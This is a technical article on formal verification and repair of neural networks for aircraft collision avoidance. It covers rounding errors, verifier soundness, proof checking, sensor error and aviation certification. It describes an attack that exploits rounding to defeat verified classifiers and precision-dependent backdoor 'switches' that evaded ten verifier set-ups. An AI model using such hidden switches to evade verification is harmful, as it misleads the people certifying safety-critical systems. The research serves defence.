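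A repair can introduce the same problem by accident. REASSURE's patches add and subtract a constant K, which must be at least as large as the biggest correction. In the two-input example, where outputs of 0.75 or more are unsafe, suppose a patch has to lower an output from 1 to 0.74 and an engineer sets K to 1,000,000. Single-precision numbers of that size are 0.0625 apart, so 1,000,000 + 0.26 − 1,000,000 comes out as 0.25. The patched output is then 0.75, which is still unsafe. Setting K to 1 avoids the problem.

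### Whether 35 or 36 ACAS Xu networks are unsafe

Verifiers also round numbers. Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex in double precision because calculating with exact fractions is usually at least ten times slower and one check can take millions of steps. After every 5,000 steps, Reluplex put its current values back into the original equations and added up the discrepancies. If the total exceeded 10⁻⁶, it rebuilt its working equations from the originals. Most checks needed two rebuilds or fewer. Katz and colleagues say this procedure increases confidence but "does not guarantee soundness".

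Yang and colleagues count 35 unsafe ACAS Xu networks, while some other studies count 36, a difference Yang and colleagues attribute to rounding. The count of 36 probably combines the 35 networks on which Reluplex reported violations of φ2 with N1,9, which violates φ7. Yang and colleagues cite Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), who reported in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* that Reluplex had found false counterexamples on N4,2 and N5,3, and that neither network violates φ2.

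This explanation doesn't quite match the figures, since removing two networks from 36 leaves 34. The figures would fit if one of the two was the network for which Reluplex had proved φ2, but then Reluplex would have had no counterexample for that network.

A false proof is much worse than a false counterexample, because no single run of the network will expose it. A false counterexample is fairly harmless, since anyone can run the network on it and see that nothing is wrong. At worst, someone repairs a network that didn't need it.

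Wang and colleagues' tool, ReluVal, avoids false proofs with outward rounding. It rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so the network's output in exact arithmetic stays between them. They found that single precision was enough for ACAS Xu. But the aircraft's computer may produce a slightly different output from the one in exact arithmetic.

### From the exact network to the deployed program

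Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, exploited this difference without altering any weights. They dimmed an image until a complete verifier could only just prove the classifier robust around it. They then took the most nearly misclassified image within the allowed range and added random changes of about 2 × 10⁻⁷, searching for an image that rounding would cause the network to misclassify. The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, each pairing an image with one of five standard ways to run the network. It succeeded in 32 of 64 cases for the fastest way, which also rounds most, and in 8 to 18 of 64 for each of the other four.

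Jia and Rinard had to search for inputs that were only barely safe. Repair can routinely leave such inputs, because it stops at the first network that passes, and the worst remaining output may be just inside the safe set. An engineer could require a margin, so that the score for clear of conflict must be at least 0.001 worse than the best advisory's, instead of worse by any amount. The margin should exceed the largest error that rounding can cause. Murray's own method calculates a limit on this error for every input near the one being certified, and it only slightly reduced the number of certificates on most of the networks tested. It covers ReLUs but not the hyperbolic tangent at the end of the rocket lander's network, because computing a hyperbolic tangent involves rounding.

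Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed one. They used sums like the one above to build switches, which they hid in a digit-recognition network. With one switch, the network was 98.11% accurate in one precision and 0.11% in the other. They tested ten verifier set-ups, and none detected this switch or the hardest of the switches that depend on the order of addition.

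These switches are deliberate sabotage, and rounding is very unlikely to produce them by chance. The result matters most to a manufacturer that buys a network from someone else. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about the computer that runs the network. If that computer always adds numbers in the same order, a verifier that uses the same order, precision and rounding rules can be practically sound. A small network on a single avionics processor could meet this condition more easily than one on a GPU, where the order of additions can change between runs.

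Another option is to verify the deployed code directly. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tried eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code in C. On average, each tool gave the right answer for 11% of the pieces, a wrong answer for 3%, and no answer for the rest.

In one of their examples, the function x / (1 + |x|), which never decreases in exact arithmetic as x grows, falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 in single precision as x rises from 15 to about 15.000003. Some specifications for the rocket lander depend on the hyperbolic tangent never decreasing, so an engineer would have to check that this holds for the version in the flight software.

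### Wrong answers from verifiers

The annual verification competition shows how often verifiers contradict each other. In 2025, the organisers ran every reported counterexample on their own machine and found some that violated the specification on one computer but not on another. They therefore scored the results twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Kaulen and colleagues list these numbers of wrong results, which include missing counterexamples:

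| Tool | Exact scoring | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

All the additional errors in the last column are claimed proofs, since each tool's number of accepted proofs falls by as much as its errors rise. Some of those proofs may be correct in exact arithmetic, because an input that misses the unsafe set by less than 10⁻⁶ is not a true counterexample. But a proof that depends on such a small margin is of little use for a program that rounds.

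A tool can score zero and still have bugs. The organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance, so they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. A fault in the verifier Marabou was found in roughly this way in 2024. According to Brix and colleagues, the rival α,β-CROWN team helped to discover that Marabou was unsound on one set of image networks, because the commercial solver inside it could report that no counterexample existed where one was expected.

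Yang and colleagues' repair loop uses the same reachability code to find faults and to confirm that they are gone. If a bug made the code miss part of the unsafe region, the loop would stop too early and certify the result. Running a second verifier of a different design on the repaired network would guard against this and take little time, since the standard ACAS Xu checks now take less than two minutes each.

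### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also output its proof for a separate program to check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) argues that verifiers are usually too complex to be proved correct, but a proof checker can be small and simple.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual proof format, a tree that records how the verifier split the problem. At the end of each branch, only linear inequalities remain, and the proof gives a multiplier for each. Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results must give a contradiction.

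The two-input example makes a small proof tree. Its inputs run from 0 to 1, and the claim is that the output y never reaches 1.5. Splitting on both units gives four branches:

| Units that are on | y ≥ 1.5 would require | Limits on the inputs, multiplied and added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2x₁ ≥ 2.5 | 2 × (x₁ ≤ 1) | 2x₁ ≤ 2 |
| h₁ | x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1.5 | (x₁ ≤ 1) + (−x₂ ≤ 0) | x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 |
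| h₂ | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2.5 | (x₁ ≤ 1) + (x₂ ≤ 1) | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 |
| Neither | 0 ≥ 1.5 | None needed | Already false |

Every branch ends in a contradiction, so the claim is true. Finding the splits and multipliers can be hard, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes doing the check with exact fractions, so that rounding in the verifier cannot cause a false proof to be accepted.

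The main obstacle is proof size. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) note that the number of splits, and therefore the size of the proof, can grow exponentially with the number of units.

The proof checker also has to be correct. Marabou's original checker was part of Marabou itself. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a later one as the first certified proof checker for neural networks. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) combine Marabou with another solver and write the proofs in a standard format that an independent program can check. They report valid proofs in the vast majority of cases. The competition doesn't yet require such proofs, but Kaulen and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal.

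Evidence from other fields suggests that the effort is worthwhile. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write verified checkers for general-purpose solvers. The project uncovered soundness faults in five solvers, including the popular z3, and in three existing proof checkers. One of the five solvers produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one it was given. An early version of one of Philipp's own checkers would still have passed verification if its "accept" and "reject" exits had been swapped. Neural network verifiers were not among these tools, but they are also large, heavily optimised programs.

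Even a fully checked proof usually concerns the network in exact arithmetic.

### Sensor error

A specification covers the inputs the network receives, which may differ from the true state of the aircraft. The input box for φ3, the head-on property, requires a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, or about 177.6°. Headings stop at 180°, so the box is only 2.4° wide, and a heading error of 3° in either direction moves any encounter out of it. The box includes an intruder at 179° but excludes one at −179°, although the two headings are only 2° apart and both are almost exactly head-on.

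If the measurement errors have a firm limit, an engineer can enlarge the box to cover them. For true distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet and errors of up to 5%, the box has to run from 1,425 to 1,890 feet. The network must then meet the requirement throughout the larger box, including at measurements that could also come from a state where different advice would be right. If the errors follow a bell curve, no finite box covers them all, so the guarantee holds only with some probability.

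ACAS Xu's averaging of scores over uncertain states creates another problem, because a network can satisfy φ3 in every one of those states while the average violates it. Suppose the intruder is either slightly to the right (state A) or slightly to the left (state B), with equal probability:

| | State A | State B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weak left | 0 | 4 | 2 |
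| Weak right | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Strong left and strong right | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The network chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so it advises a turn in either state, as φ3 requires. But clear of conflict has the lowest average score, so the system advises no turn. This problem doesn't arise when a property requires one particular advisory, such as strong right in φ5, because an advisory with the lowest score in every possible state also has the lowest average.

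### Inputs outside the verified range

A network produces an output for any input, even one far outside the range the proof covers. A monitor can detect this with two comparisons per input variable, but the system then needs a fallback, such as a simpler controller.

An easier solution for the rocket lander would be to clip the position, velocity and rate of spin in software to the proven range before they reach the network. If the rocket spun faster than the limit, the network would receive the limit instead. The two tilt properties require the same signs at any rate of spin in a given direction, so the proof would then cover every rate of spin, as well as every position and speed. The command might still be too weak, because the network would be responding to a slower spin than the real one.

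### What aviation authorities ask for

Developers normally follow DO-178C for airborne software and ARP4754A for aircraft systems. Both standards prescribe a fixed sequence of documented phases, which suits machine learning poorly because engineers train, test and retrain in cycles. Christensen and colleagues summarise how regulators are responding.

A concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes a W-shaped development process. The conventional V-shaped process runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The W adds phases for training the model, verifying it, and "learning assurance", evidence that the training produced a model fit for its purpose. The process also sets separate objectives for the implementation, so it covers the gap between the exact network and the deployed program.

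The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also issued initial guidance on certifying AI. Its 2026 orders for ACAS Xu equipment do not concern AI certification, because the ACAS Xu standard uses a lookup table.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are jointly writing a detailed standard for machine learning in aviation, AS6983 (ED-324 in Europe). Christensen and colleagues still described it as "forthcoming" in August 2026.

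EASA considers statistical testing alone insufficient. That leaves a clear role for formal proofs, but they meet only some of the objectives:

| EASA asks for | What a proof of an input-output specification adds | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Verification against formal requirements | Covers every input in the box | Behaviour that no property describes |
| Stable behaviour across all intended operating conditions, including rare ones | Covers rare inputs that tests would miss | Conditions outside the boxes |
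| A measurable limit on errors with new data | Almost nothing | Statistical evidence or comparison with the full table |
| Correct implementation | Helps if the proof allows for the deployed arithmetic | Tests of the code on the actual computer |

The second row is the hardest for ACAS Xu because the published properties cover very little of the input space. An earlier certification argument for an ACAS Xu controller avoided this problem by treating the whole lookup table as the specification and using a Safety Net to guarantee that the controller agrees with it.

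The required evidence also depends on how much harm a failure could do. Christensen and colleagues cite machine-learning applications that fit existing processes up to level C on a scale from E to A, where A is for failures that could be catastrophic. One such application recognises runway signs. They say AI above level C needs dedicated assurance methods. A wrong collision-avoidance advisory could be catastrophic, so networks like these would probably need such methods.

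### Repairing a network during certification

A repair produces a new model. In a W-shaped process, it would therefore send the work back to the training phase, and the engineers would have to repeat the verification that follows. To make the change traceable, they would need to record at least:

- the weights before and after the repair;
- the property that failed and the unsafe inputs that prompted the repair;
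- any training data that the repair added;
- the random seed and the number of attempts;
- the versions of the verifier and the deployed software.

The number of attempts matters because repair by retraining depends partly on chance. If the engineers keep the best of several attempts, they need to test that network on fresh data, because its score on the data used to choose it is partly luck.

Retraining can change every output, so engineers have to repeat all the earlier proofs and tests. The standard ACAS Xu checks take a few hours at most, but a closed-loop analysis can take far longer.

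Local repairs keep more of the old evidence valid. Where a REASSURE patch is inactive, it adds exactly zero even in floating point, so earlier test results for those inputs still apply. ReachECO's correction table lists every changed cell, so an inspector could compare the changes with the fault that prompted the repair. But closed-loop results may still need repeating, because a changed command in one cell can take the aircraft into states it would not have reached before.

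Engineers have to verify the network after their last change to it. If they repair and verify a network, then convert its weights from 32 bits to 16 to save memory, the proof applies only to the 32-bit version. They would have to verify the 16-bit version too, using the same arithmetic as the aircraft's computer.
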